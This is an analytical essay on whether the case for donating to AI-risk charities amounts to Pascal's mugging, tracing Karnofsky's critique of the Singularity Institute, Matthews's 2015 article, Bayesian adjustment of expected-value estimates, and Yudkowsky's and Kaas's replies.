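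Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, is often cited by the institute's critics. In a short passage headed "But if there's even a chance …", he describes supporters telling him that the institute's goal was so important that it would be a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff not especially capable. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, which he had given mathematical reasons for rejecting in 2011. He added that the institute's most prominent people agreed with him that the argument was invalid.

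The tiny probability in this passage is the chance that one charity succeeds, which depends on its staff and plans as well as on the danger. Karnofsky did not say that an AI catastrophe was wildly improbable. He listed common doubts about the scenario, such as whether advanced AI would arrive soon enough to matter, be as powerful as the institute supposed, or choose to attack people. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to be worth investing in.

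His main objections were about the institute's plan, which was to develop a theory of "Friendliness" so that the first very powerful AI would have goals in harmony with human ones:

- **The plan was dangerous even if it worked as intended.** Suppose the institute built such an AI, believed it had a watertight argument that its goals were safe, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. Karnofsky still put the probability of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and a small error in the goals or in the machine's picture of the world could be fatal.
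- **The institute overlooked a safer kind of AI.** Google Maps scores possible routes, shows you the best one and leaves the driving to you. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought a very intelligent tool was possible, far safer, and perhaps good enough at research to make earlier work on Friendliness pointless.
- **The scenario needed many things to go a particular way.** It assumed a sudden jump to an AI vastly better than people at everything. Karnofsky expected specialised tools to change the world first, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He put the probability that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant above 90%.

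Karnofsky did not combine these figures himself, but together they give a rough idea of how small he thought the chance of success was. If there is less than a 10% chance that the theory matters, and less than a 10% chance that an AI built on it turns out well, the plan has less than a 1% chance of working, even before you ask whether a small charity could build the AI ahead of everyone else. The chance could be far lower than 1%, but nothing in Karnofsky's objections depends on a probability as small as the one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger.

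Karnofsky's more damaging claim was that the institute's research would most likely make no difference to the risk of extinction, but would increase the risk if it had any effect. The reader on GiveWell's blog had raised the same worry in 2010. A defender can point to astronomical stakes when a gift has a tiny chance of helping, but larger stakes only make a gift worse if it is more likely to do harm than good. To answer the objection, the institute had to show that its approach made AI safer.

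Karnofsky also doubted the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements and seemed to avoid tests of its own competence. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, over a fifth of that year's budget. After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the institute had not clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky (2016), who had by then changed his mind about AI risk, recalled that his earlier view was also influenced by the institute's staff, who seemed to think they might build the first human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

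Karnofsky called reducing the risk of global catastrophes, including human extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause" and said that GiveWell planned to look into it. He said that anyone determined to give to it could set money aside for a better organisation. He rejected the inference that because a problem is enormously important, donors should fund the only group working on it. That inference can be wrong at any level of risk.

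### The argument reaches the press

By 2015 the dispute had spread well beyond LessWrong. That January, the website Edge put its annual question to a large group of scientists and writers, asking what they thought about machines that think. *The Great AI Swindle*, Dylan Evans's (2015) answer, called worry about unfriendly AI "the smart person's Kool Aid". Evans allowed that superintelligent machines might pose some danger, but he thought many other risks this century were more probable and more pressing. He said that people who worry about AI reply that even a very low probability deserves some attention when the threat is to humanity's existence. He called this Pascal's mugging, and noted that some of the argument's most vocal proponents had been the first to identify the fallacy.

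Evans wrote of "a small chance of unfriendly AI, or a small chance of preventing it". The first is the baseline risk and the second is close to the chance of making a difference, and he gave no figure for either. A commenter on a LessWrong repost of the essay replied that Evans's case rested mainly on treating "improbable" as if it meant the absurd improbability of Pascal's wager, without any argument that the risk was even improbable. That seems right to me as a reading of the essay's logic. Another reader pointed out that Evans could just as well have compared the spending to insurance, where you pay a modest sum in case something unlikely and devastating happens.

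He had a better point about the stakes. He wrote that it is easy "to make the sums come out right" if you invent billions of future people who live for billions of years and are far happier than anyone alive. This objection applies to any calculation with astronomical stakes, and would apply even if he were wrong about the probabilities.

The rest of the essay is about motives. Evans thought that clever people fell for the argument because it flattered them to be among the few who might save mankind, and because it brought some of them a good income from wealthy donors. But one person who wrote a book on the subject said it had earned him less than the minimum wage. Evans also noted that GiveWell refused to endorse any of their organisations. But GiveWell recommends very few charities of any kind, as LessWrong readers objected, and Karnofsky had called the cause promising in the same post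 in which he declined to recommend the institute. Even if Evans were right about the motives, they would not be evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

### Seventeen zeros or sixty-five

The best-known version of the charge came that summer from the journalist Dylan Matthews. From 31 July to 2 August, he attended a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He reported on it for Vox in an article that NextBillion (2015) reposted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. He knew the movement through its work on global poverty, but found that much of the conference was about AI.

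When Matthews questioned this, a common answer was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk" still beat fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes this passage. Matthews replied that you could use this logic to defend just about anything. In the comments under *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey's reply to the article, another attendee confirmed that people at the conference had made this argument and pointed out that Matthews had attributed it to people he met, not to MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called.

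Bostrom estimated that 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each would be possible if people learned to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers. Matthews quoted his conclusion that, even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying the quoted figures gives 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more. Bostrom's conclusion is the same with either number, which makes it easy to see why Matthews was suspicious of the calculation.

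Matthews then tried the calculation on a donation. Perhaps giving $1,000 to MIRI reduces the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying that by 10⁵² lives gives 10³⁵ lives saved in expectation, which makes it a brilliant donation. Or perhaps it reduces the probability by only 10⁻⁶⁵, which saves a ten-trillionth of a life. He wrote that the numbers were "literally just made up", and that nobody understood the risk well enough to tell which was closer to the truth. So the tiny probability he meant was also the chance of making a difference, in his case with a single gift to a single charity.

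Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that nobody should use a probability as small as Matthews's lower figure. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he imagines a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second, a tornado sucks the researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The 2016 election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders has just ended in an exact tie, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplies the probabilities and gets 10⁻⁶⁵. He took Matthews's figure to be 10⁻⁶⁶, so he said this story was ten times as likely as a donation preventing catastrophe. Matthews's own calculation gives 10⁻⁶⁵, which makes the two equally likely, but the correction hardly makes the figure more reasonable.

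Alexander shows that 10⁻⁶⁵ is too low to take seriously, but not that 10⁻¹⁷ is about right. His last argument doesn't work, at least as he states it. He says that even if Matthews is right about AI, the yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, and the same reasoning about existential risk applies to it. But that is the chance of an impact, while Matthews's figure was the change in risk that a $1,000 gift would make. Alexander would need to estimate how much $1,000 reduces the chance of an impact.

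Carey made the related objection that uncertainty does not justify a tiny number. He argued that if you really don't know whether safety research will work, your estimate should be nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰, and that Matthews had not even shown that the chance of doing useful research was below one in a hundred. This is persuasive about the field as a whole. A single gift has a much smaller chance of averting the catastrophe, but that chance need not be anywhere near Matthews's numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100 million research programme has a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe. A gift of $1,000 pays for one hundred-thousandth of the programme, so its share of that chance is one in ten million, which is ten billion times the larger of Matthews's two figures.

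Being unable to tell 10⁻¹⁷ from 10⁻⁶⁵ also doesn't prevent us from calculating. If you think the two are equally likely to be right, your overall probability is their average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The gift then saves 5 × 10³⁴ lives in expectation, half as many as before. Even if you are 99.9999% sure that the lower figure is correct, you still get 10²⁹ lives. Matthews's uncertainty barely matters in an expected value calculation because the larger figure dominates the sum. I think this explains what bothered him more than it refutes him, since an argument that still holds when we are almost certain it is wrong by 48 orders of magnitude is a lot like the mugger's.

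Matthews also questioned whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. He worried that the usual remedy, more AI research, might bring the catastrophe closer, a milder form of Karnofsky's objection. Carey answered that much of the work was political or strategic, and that the technical part aimed to advance safety faster than capability.

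Some effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the article was well worth reading and that the movement should take its criticisms seriously. Matthews himself was later harsher about the article. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss AI. He blamed his trust in mainstream institutions, which had shown no alarm in 2015, and a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. He still doesn't accept every prediction from the people he met at the conference, and says they disagree widely among themselves. He regrets having thought AI too speculative to take seriously, but he doesn't mention Pascal or withdraw his criticism of multiplying small chances by 10⁵² lives.

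## Why did Holden Karnofsky distrust very large expected values?

Matthews complained that the numbers were made up. An expected value calculation gives a made-up number the same weight as a measured one, and Karnofsky had proposed a remedy for this four years earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). His proposal remains the most developed technical form of the objection. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

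Karnofsky objected to ranking charities by what he called "explicit expected value". People who use this method multiply several rough guesses to estimate how much good a dollar does. They admit that the estimate is unreliable, but take it at face value because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples was the familiar argument that charities working to prevent human extinction are worth backing at "any imaginable probability of success".

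He thought this method failed in ordinary cases too. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and you also guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By this method, you should fund the research. The method also gives charities a reason to keep quiet about their work, since the details might show that they achieve less than they would in theory. According to GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, the organisation was very interested in such estimates when it started, but came to trust them less because they tended to be extremely rough and some were badly flawed.

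### Weighing an estimate against experience

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews that average 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would rightly trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. By this method, the first restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, and the second about 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and it takes a lot of real reviews to outweigh them.

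A charity has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky and Amodei used bell curves (normal distributions) instead. The first curve, the prior, describes how much good actions of this kind usually do. It is centred on zero, which stands for the average action, and has variance *P*. Variance measures how widely the values spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. The second curve describes the estimate. It is centred on the claimed value *X*, and its variance *E* shows how far off the estimate could be.

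Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine a prior with new evidence, then gives an average of the two centres. Each centre gets a weight of one divided by its variance, so the less certain number counts for less:

corrected value = (0 × 1/*P* + *X* × 1/*E*) / (1/*P* + 1/*E*) = *X* × *P*/(*P* + *E*)

Suppose *P* is 1 and someone claims a value of 1,000. If *E* is also 1, the corrected value is 1,000 × 1/2, or 500. If *E* is 1,000,000, which means a standard deviation of 1,000, the corrected value is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The corrected value is about 500,000 times smaller in the second case because the estimate is much rougher.

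### When the error grows with the claim

Karnofsky then applied this to Pascal's mugging. He supposed that the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so the standard deviation of the error is *X*. *E* is then *X*², and with *P* equal to 1 the corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This peaks at 0.5 when *X* is 1, then falls as *X* grows, and is just under 1/*X* for large claims.

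So the more people the mugger threatens to harm, the less you should worry. Karnofsky found this intuitive, and said that a threat to harm one person should worry you more than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3^^^3. Bostrom's Pascal lost his wallet because he gave every promise the same probability, however large the promise was. On Karnofsky's view, the probability falls faster than the promise grows, while under the leverage penalty it falls only in proportion.

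Many people discount the mugger's claim by assuming it is 99.99% likely to be worthless. For a claim of one million, that still leaves an expected value of 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about one millionth. He thought the usual discount failed because people choose its size without considering how far the claim is from the prior. In a note above the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he called his approach a "solution" to the mugging that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed before.

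GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from that autumn, applies the formula to choosing a charity. If *K* independent, equally rough estimates agree, the variance of their combined error falls to *X*²/*K*, and the corrected value can rise as high as half the square root of *K*. The table gives corrected values for a prior with variance 1. "Error" here means the standard deviation of an estimate's error.

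| Claim *X* | One estimate, error of 1 | One estimate, error equal to *X* | 100 independent estimates, each with error equal to *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A charity whose payoff rests on one rough guess therefore gains nothing by promising a larger payoff, and would do better to find a second line of evidence. Karnofsky warned that several cost-effectiveness calculations are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions. GiveWell preferred to check a charity's story from many angles, as an investigative journalist would.

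Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim. He suggested that it might equal half the claim, or the claim's square root. If the error is half the claim, the corrected value still peaks and then falls, though the peak is twice as high. If the error is the square root, the corrected value is *X*/(1 + *X*), which keeps rising towards 1. So whether a larger claim can count for less depends on how fast the error grows with the claim.

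Karnofsky answered that the error has to grow in proportion to the estimate for the chance that the charity is no better than average to stay at about 16%. This is a good defence for back-of-the-envelope guesses. Under Ord's square-root rule, a claim of 100 would have an error of 10, which puts an average charity ten standard deviations below the estimate. You would become almost certain that the charity was better than average just by making a bolder guess.

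If a charity has a 16% chance of achieving nothing and an 84% chance of achieving *X*, its expected value keeps growing with *X*, so a constant chance of failure doesn't by itself make large claims worthless. In Karnofsky's formula, expected value doesn't keep growing with *X* because of the shape of his prior.

### The thin tails of the prior

A bell curve gives almost no probability to values far from its centre. In a comment on the follow-up, the researcher Carl Shulman put the chance of a charity being more than four standard deviations above the middle at one in tens of thousands, and more than seven at one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. On Karnofsky's curve, a charity 100 times as good as one that beats 90% of the others would be about 128 standard deviations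 above the middle, which has a chance below one in 10³⁵⁰⁰. Shulman concluded that no conceivable evidence could convince someone with this prior that a charity was that good, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be more likely. They couldn't accept, even in hindsight, that the smallpox vaccine did far more good than most spending.

This seems to conflict with the first worked case, where a precise estimate raised the value from 0 to 500. The formula gives 500 only because it assumes the estimate's errors also follow a bell curve, which makes a big mistake practically impossible. But 500 is 500 standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so it is extremely unlikely under either one. Yudkowsky remarked that two curves with so little overlap should almost never occur, and that when they do, you should doubt your assumptions.

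Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) develops these objections at length. MIRI paid for the post, and Karnofsky gave feedback on it. Kaas accepts that we should shrink rough estimates, but argues that only an extreme prior would shrink them enough to make donating to a competent existential risk charity a bad choice.

To show how extreme this prior is, he imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has an astronomical future that we can save, and is otherwise fair. If dozens of heads in a row would change your mind, your prior can't be that low. On Karnofsky's bell curve, a value of 1,000 would need about 720,000 heads in a row to become as probable as an average one.

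A prior with a heavier tail, which gives more probability to extreme values, shrinks large claims much less. Karnofsky preferred a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude. Suppose charities typically differ by a factor of ten and estimates are typically off by a factor of ten. A claim that a charity is a million times as good as the median then shrinks to about a thousand times. Kaas adds that the expected value is an average of the values themselves rather than their logarithms, which favours the high end. In this example, that raises the answer to nearly 4,000 times. But if the error in the logarithm grows with the claim, even this prior eventually discounts bigger claims more.

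Kaas also tries a power law, which has an even heavier tail. He supposes that a charity has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, as good international aid might, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 100,000, as an existential risk charity might. He thinks one-in-a-million odds can be overcome, because you can dismiss most charities at a glance, and even a shortlist of 100 that contained one such charity would be good enough. The second kind of charity is 1,000 times rarer than the first but 100 times better, so it needs evidence only about ten times as strong to come out ahead.

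Kaas's other approach drops the curves and treats a charity as an all-or-nothing bet, where the estimate is either right or worth nothing. In a talk, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had estimated that research on AI risk saves about eight existing lives per dollar. Kaas compares this with aid at $1,000 per life, and finds that aid is the better choice only if the chance that her estimate is right is below roughly one in 10,000. But her figure is a product of guesses of the kind Karnofsky distrusted, so we can't use Kaas's threshold to judge whether its chance of being right is higher than that.

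Priors with heavier tails can also bring back Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. If it doesn't, vast impacts dominate the calculation before you have any evidence, as they do in Yudkowsky's original puzzle. Kaas's power law meets this condition and still lets good evidence outweigh the prior, which is a gap in Karnofsky's case. Kaas also argued that a prior should come from a model of the world rather than being chosen because it leads to sensible decisions.

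*Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (Lewis, 2014) later offered a geometric way to work out how far to shrink an estimate. Lewis thought this method supported GiveWell's habit of discounting high estimates and showed why research to make them more accurate is valuable.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied to Kaas that he didn't hold the view the title seemed to attribute to him. He said he had always agreed that the adjustment doesn't defeat existential risk charity, but does defeat a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make an impact. He thought both sides agreed that vast stakes neither disqualify a charity nor prove that it is a good one, and he expected to disagree with Kaas about how strong the argument had to be.

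His main reply was that his prior described how good an action is compared with other actions, and did not imply that any particular event was improbable. Suppose one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The first looks 2 × 10²⁰ times better. That ratio could be too high because the first chance is overestimated or because the second action has effects that nobody counted. For example, the person saved may help others and have some tiny influence on the whole future.

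This answers an argument of Shulman's that Kaas had repeated. Shulman had reasoned that if humanity has a vast future, some charities, such as those that tracked dangerous asteroids, must do immense good. A prior that rules out such charities would therefore also rule out the vast future, and we could predict our own doom by reasoning alone. But if ordinary actions affect the vast future too, asteroid tracking might not be so far above average, and the prediction of doom doesn't follow. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who made the same point in the thread, added that successes such as the smallpox vaccine count against the prior only if people could have known beforehand how valuable they would be.

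Kaas had considered these indirect effects and called the argument potentially compelling, but thought it would be a major coincidence if the best way to save lives in poor countries were also the best way to make humanity safer. He seems right. The indirect effects can narrow a gap of 10²⁰, but they give no reason to think it closes completely.

Karnofsky also defended very low priors. If someone promises to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, you must give some numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, yet you believe them when they announce one of those numbers. The example shows that evidence can overcome a tiny prior, but it doesn't justify the bell curve. The announcement is strong evidence because a liar would have been just as unlikely to name that particular number. A high estimate of a charity's value is weaker evidence, because people who exaggerate tend to name large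 figures.

Karnofsky also gave a more practical reason in the comments on the GiveWell follow-up. Rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had worked out. He therefore applied a substantial discount even to a claim of a "1% chance of saving the world". Kaas replied that a few failures are only moderate evidence. If ten projects each had a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time.

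### The argument and AI

Karnofsky's adjustment applies to AI when someone's case for a donation, a job or a policy rests on a rough estimate of its impact. It does not show that an AI catastrophe is improbable, because the record of how often grand promises about charities have come true has no bearing on what a superintelligent machine would do.

The adjustment can shrink the claimed effect of a gift to almost nothing, but it does not change the baseline risk. A critic would need evidence about AI to argue that the danger is remote.

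Karnofsky did not use the formula to dismiss large dangers. By the time of the exchange with Kaas, global catastrophic risks were a priority for GiveWell Labs, the part of GiveWell that looked beyond well-proven charities. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he called an interest in these risks "the right answer" and doubted that anyone should draw a sharp line between them and extinction risks.

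In his comments on the 2011 GiveWell post, Amodei also distinguished between a danger and people's ability to reduce it. The existential risks he took seriously then were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and he didn't mention AI. He called biological warfare an enormous potential problem but thought it was too far off for people to do much about yet. He was confident that if anyone came to understand such a threat well enough to counter it, a detailed calculation would favour doing so.

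## Did the people warning about AI argue from tiny probabilities?

Yudkowsky supplied some of the best evidence on both sides in 2011. In an interview that year, Baez told him that he wanted to do something about the mass extinction of species, and asked how soon AI might arrive. Yudkowsky replied that the choice between the two causes should not depend on the timing. He asked Baez to imagine a thriving civilisation that saves 95% of today's species and another that saves only 80%, and to compare that difference with the gap between a universe where intelligent life thrives and one where it dies out or "the wrong sort of AI self-improves". He thought the second difference mattered so much more that even a large probability of saving the extra species was "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of preventing the loss of intelligent life.

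Here Yudkowsky, one of the main people warning about AI, recommends multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes, which is what the critics objected to. He gave Baez no figure for the danger from AI, but he didn't need one if tiny probabilities are enough.

He gave another reason in the same answer. He said that about a hundred thousand researchers and billions of dollars a year were already going into saving species, while hardly anyone worked on some of the major threats to humanity's survival. If ten people had been working on environmentalism and millions on Friendly AI, he could imagine sending the next dollar to environmentalism. So he cared whether an extra person would make a difference, even though he also said that almost any chance would be enough.

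### "Easily larger than 10%"

In the discussion on Baez's blog, the science fiction writer Greg Egan thought the scenario immensely unlikely. Yudkowsky told him he thought the odds of badly made AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%". If someone could show by a qualitative argument that the odds were under 1%, he added, AI would probably be the wrong use of extra resources, and "we'll drop the AI business from consideration until everything more realistic has been handled".

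Someone who argues from tiny probabilities has no reason to set a minimum of 1%, so this reply is strong evidence against the charge. But Yudkowsky also said that if AI fell below the minimum, the resources should go to other neglected threats to humanity's existence, such as nanotechnology, and "of course" not to global warming. He was using probability to choose among existential risks, and the size of the stakes to rank existential risks above everything else. Yudkowsky answered Egan's objection, which was about the probability of one particular danger, but someone who objected to the ranking would have got the same answer as Baez.

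The 10% was also one man's guess, and Yudkowsky offered no calculation for it. He gave no date by which the disaster should have happened, saying that he had no logical way of knowing the timescale and was reluctant to make one up. When the comment reached LessWrong, one reader welcomed it with "Finally, some quantification!" and then asked what exactly it meant. The reader would have been grateful for calculations supporting even the weakest interpretation, that a compelling argument puts the odds at 1% or more.

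Another reader tried to supply the missing argument. It had four steps, and it assumed that our civilisation lasts long enough for them to matter:

1. Someone writes a program that can modify itself and reaches human-level intelligence.
2. The program improves itself until people can no longer predict in detail what it will do.
3. It can escape from any box people put it in.
4. It could then wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to.

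The reader gave each step a high probability and found it hard to imagine anyone rationally getting a total below 12%. A lower total is easy to imagine, though. Four steps at 59% each give about 12%, and four at 30% each give 0.8%, which is below Yudkowsky's minimum. The steps also cover only whether an AI could kill everyone. The reader took it almost for granted that a computer told to kill you would try, but that is little evidence of how likely anyone is to build a machine with such a goal.

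A third reader offered to bet against Yudkowsky's claim at odds of 1000 to 1. Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect the winnings, so the sceptic risked nothing by offering, and accepting would be foolish even for someone who puts the risk at 90%. For the bet to mean something, the sceptic would have to pay first and get the money back with interest if humanity is still here on an agreed date. Still, the offer shows that readers of a site friendly to Yudkowsky did not simply accept his number.

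Others had described the Singularity Institute's case in similar terms before the exchange with Egan. In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarised it as the claim that an advanced AI built without a proof that it was Friendly would "probably" improve very suddenly, and that the result would probably be a superhuman machine whose values left no room for people. He said he didn't accept the premises, but he did not complain that the institute was relying on a remote chance, which a critic would have had good reason to mention.

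### A large payoff does not make a wager Pascalian

By 2011 Yudkowsky had already explained why he thought the comparison with Pascal was a mistake. In *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, the 2009 post in which he complained about people who dismiss any gamble with a large payoff, he set out the reasoning he thought they were following. His example was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them:

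1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore the argument for it would work even if the probability were tiny.
3. Therefore the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore there is no point in thinking about it.

An argument that would still work with a tiny probability doesn't have to rely on one. Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager failed because the Christian God was exponentially improbable, given the complexity of the hypothesis, and because equally improbable rival gods cancelled it out. He argued that cryonics has neither problem, because what neuroscience suggests about how brains store memories implies that it would work, provided that the technology keeps advancing and the company looking after the body survives. A patient could wake in a dystopia and not be allowed to die, but he considered such outcomes too exotic to cancel the good ones.

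His other example was an infinite future. The post grew out of a lunch where he said that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh all our finite mistakes, and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He answered that known physics rules out unlimited computation, but many simple sets of physical laws would allow it, and one more discovery as big as quantum mechanics might show that ours do. He therefore thought the possibility deserved a good deal of probability "purely on merit".

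This example is much weaker than cryonics. As in Pascal's wager, the infinite payoff swamps every probability, so however large the chance of an infinite future is, it doesn't affect the result. The post mentions AI only in passing, in the remark that started the conversation. Applying its argument to AI requires two more claims, that the loss is finite and that the evidence makes the probability large enough, and the post gives no support for the second.

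Some LessWrong readers thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed Pascal. One pointed out that Pascal started from even odds that God exists. By then Yudkowsky had typed three times, in capitals, that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define the wager. He replied that the wager would make much more sense at even odds, and that people call it a fallacy because Pascal and later writers claimed it also works at much lower odds.

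The reader had a good answer to this, an imaginary "Pascal Scam" in which someone announces a 50% chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His listeners don't believe the 50%, but they pay anyway, because the expected number of deaths is enormous at any probability they are willing to name. On this account, an argument that states a high probability can still be a Pascal's wager if nobody's decision depends on that probability.

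A better test than the size of the probability is whether the person would act differently if it were much lower. One LessWrong reader's case for cryonics passes this test, because his plans depended on the odds. He estimated a 95% chance that preserving the brain is enough to preserve the mind, an 80% chance that freezing keeps the necessary information, a 30% chance that a future society can recover it, and a 20% chance that he stays frozen and someone decides to revive him. Multiplied together, these give a little under 5%. He signed up at $20 a month, but said that at ten times the price he would have waited until he was much richer. Another reader pointed out that he had left out the chance of dying in a way that makes good preservation possible, and he agreed that this mattered for someone young.

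Yudkowsky's reply to Egan also passes the test, at least for AI, because he said what would make him stop, but his answer to Baez fails it.

Kaas drew on a talk by Anna Salamon that estimated eight lives saved per dollar. Salamon gave an 80% chance that people eventually build AI, an 80% chance that it kills us if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that we manage to develop the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason we manage. The product is between 7% and 8%. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky had promised to disown it if it offered no more than one chance in 2,000 of saving the world, because he did not take on long-term projects at such odds. He did not disown it after watching, and he remarked that people start internet companies for a 7% chance of a large payoff.

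His critic objected to the 30%. A donor who accepts it has to believe there is a 30% chance that humanity will survive if the donor funds this organisation and die out otherwise, and the critic doubted that any donor was so sure. Salamon's argument would be an ordinary gamble if her figures were right, but critics had good reason to doubt the last one, and they could reject it without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

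### Szilard, Rabi and Fermi

Yudkowsky argues most fully against Pascalian reasoning in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, posted in 2013 shortly before *Pascal’s Muggle*. He begins by saying that anyone who plans their life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed in practice", then turns to a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb.

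The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction, and therefore nuclear weapons, might be possible. He wanted Enrico Fermi to take this seriously, so he asked a more prestigious friend, Isidor Rabi, to talk to him. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

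Rabi does seem to be multiplying a low probability by a large loss, but Yudkowsky's lesson from the story was that Fermi's number was too low. No known physics made a chain reaction improbable. Physicists should have expected one from what they already knew, and would have had to learn some new fact to find out that it was impossible. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had made the figure up because he felt that a senior scientist ought to be sceptical. Had Fermi foreseen Rabi's answer, he might just as easily have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand.

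Yudkowsky argues that people make two mistakes that sometimes cancel out. They talk themselves into tiny probabilities, and then they multiply these by huge stakes and act anyway. A person who gives up only the multiplying will ignore real dangers, which is what he means by being half rational. He gives examples of how to produce a tiny probability for almost anything. You can list every condition that has to hold before your action matters and leave out the other ways it could matter. You can also class Szilard with other people who think the fate of the world depends on them, most of whom are cranks. Yudkowsky rejects any rule of this kind if it would doom a planet that really was in danger.

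His diagnosis of Fermi may be unfair, as he half admits, since Fermi was famous for his estimates. A bigger weakness in the comparison with AI is that physicists could find out in a laboratory whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for Szilard's idea to work, while in 2013 nobody could run a similar experiment on whether a machine much smarter than people would turn against them. The advice to "take the evidence at face value" is much less helpful when people disagree about what the evidence is than when everybody can look at the same physics.

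Near the end of the post he rejects "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. Elsewhere he gave two reasons. If one way of protecting humanity has a tiny chance of working, there should be another with a moderate chance, and the money should go to that one. He also considers it "logically rude" to argue that a probability could be as small as you like, because this tells the other person that the facts don't matter.

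Defenders seldom mention that Yudkowsky qualifies the disavowal in the same paragraph of the 2013 post. He says you cannot justifiably trade "tiny probabilities of x-risk improvement" for work that does not help to bring about a happy intergalactic civilisation. He had told Baez the same thing two years earlier. He still held that a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs ordinary good works, but he thought nobody would ever need to rely on that view because better chances were available. The passage therefore doesn't answer the Pascal objection for a reader who doubts that better chances are available.

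Yudkowsky added a note that his rule applied to whole projects. One extra dollar given to a large effort will always raise the probability of success only slightly, he wrote, and this is "not Pascal's Wager" unless the whole effort has only a tiny chance.

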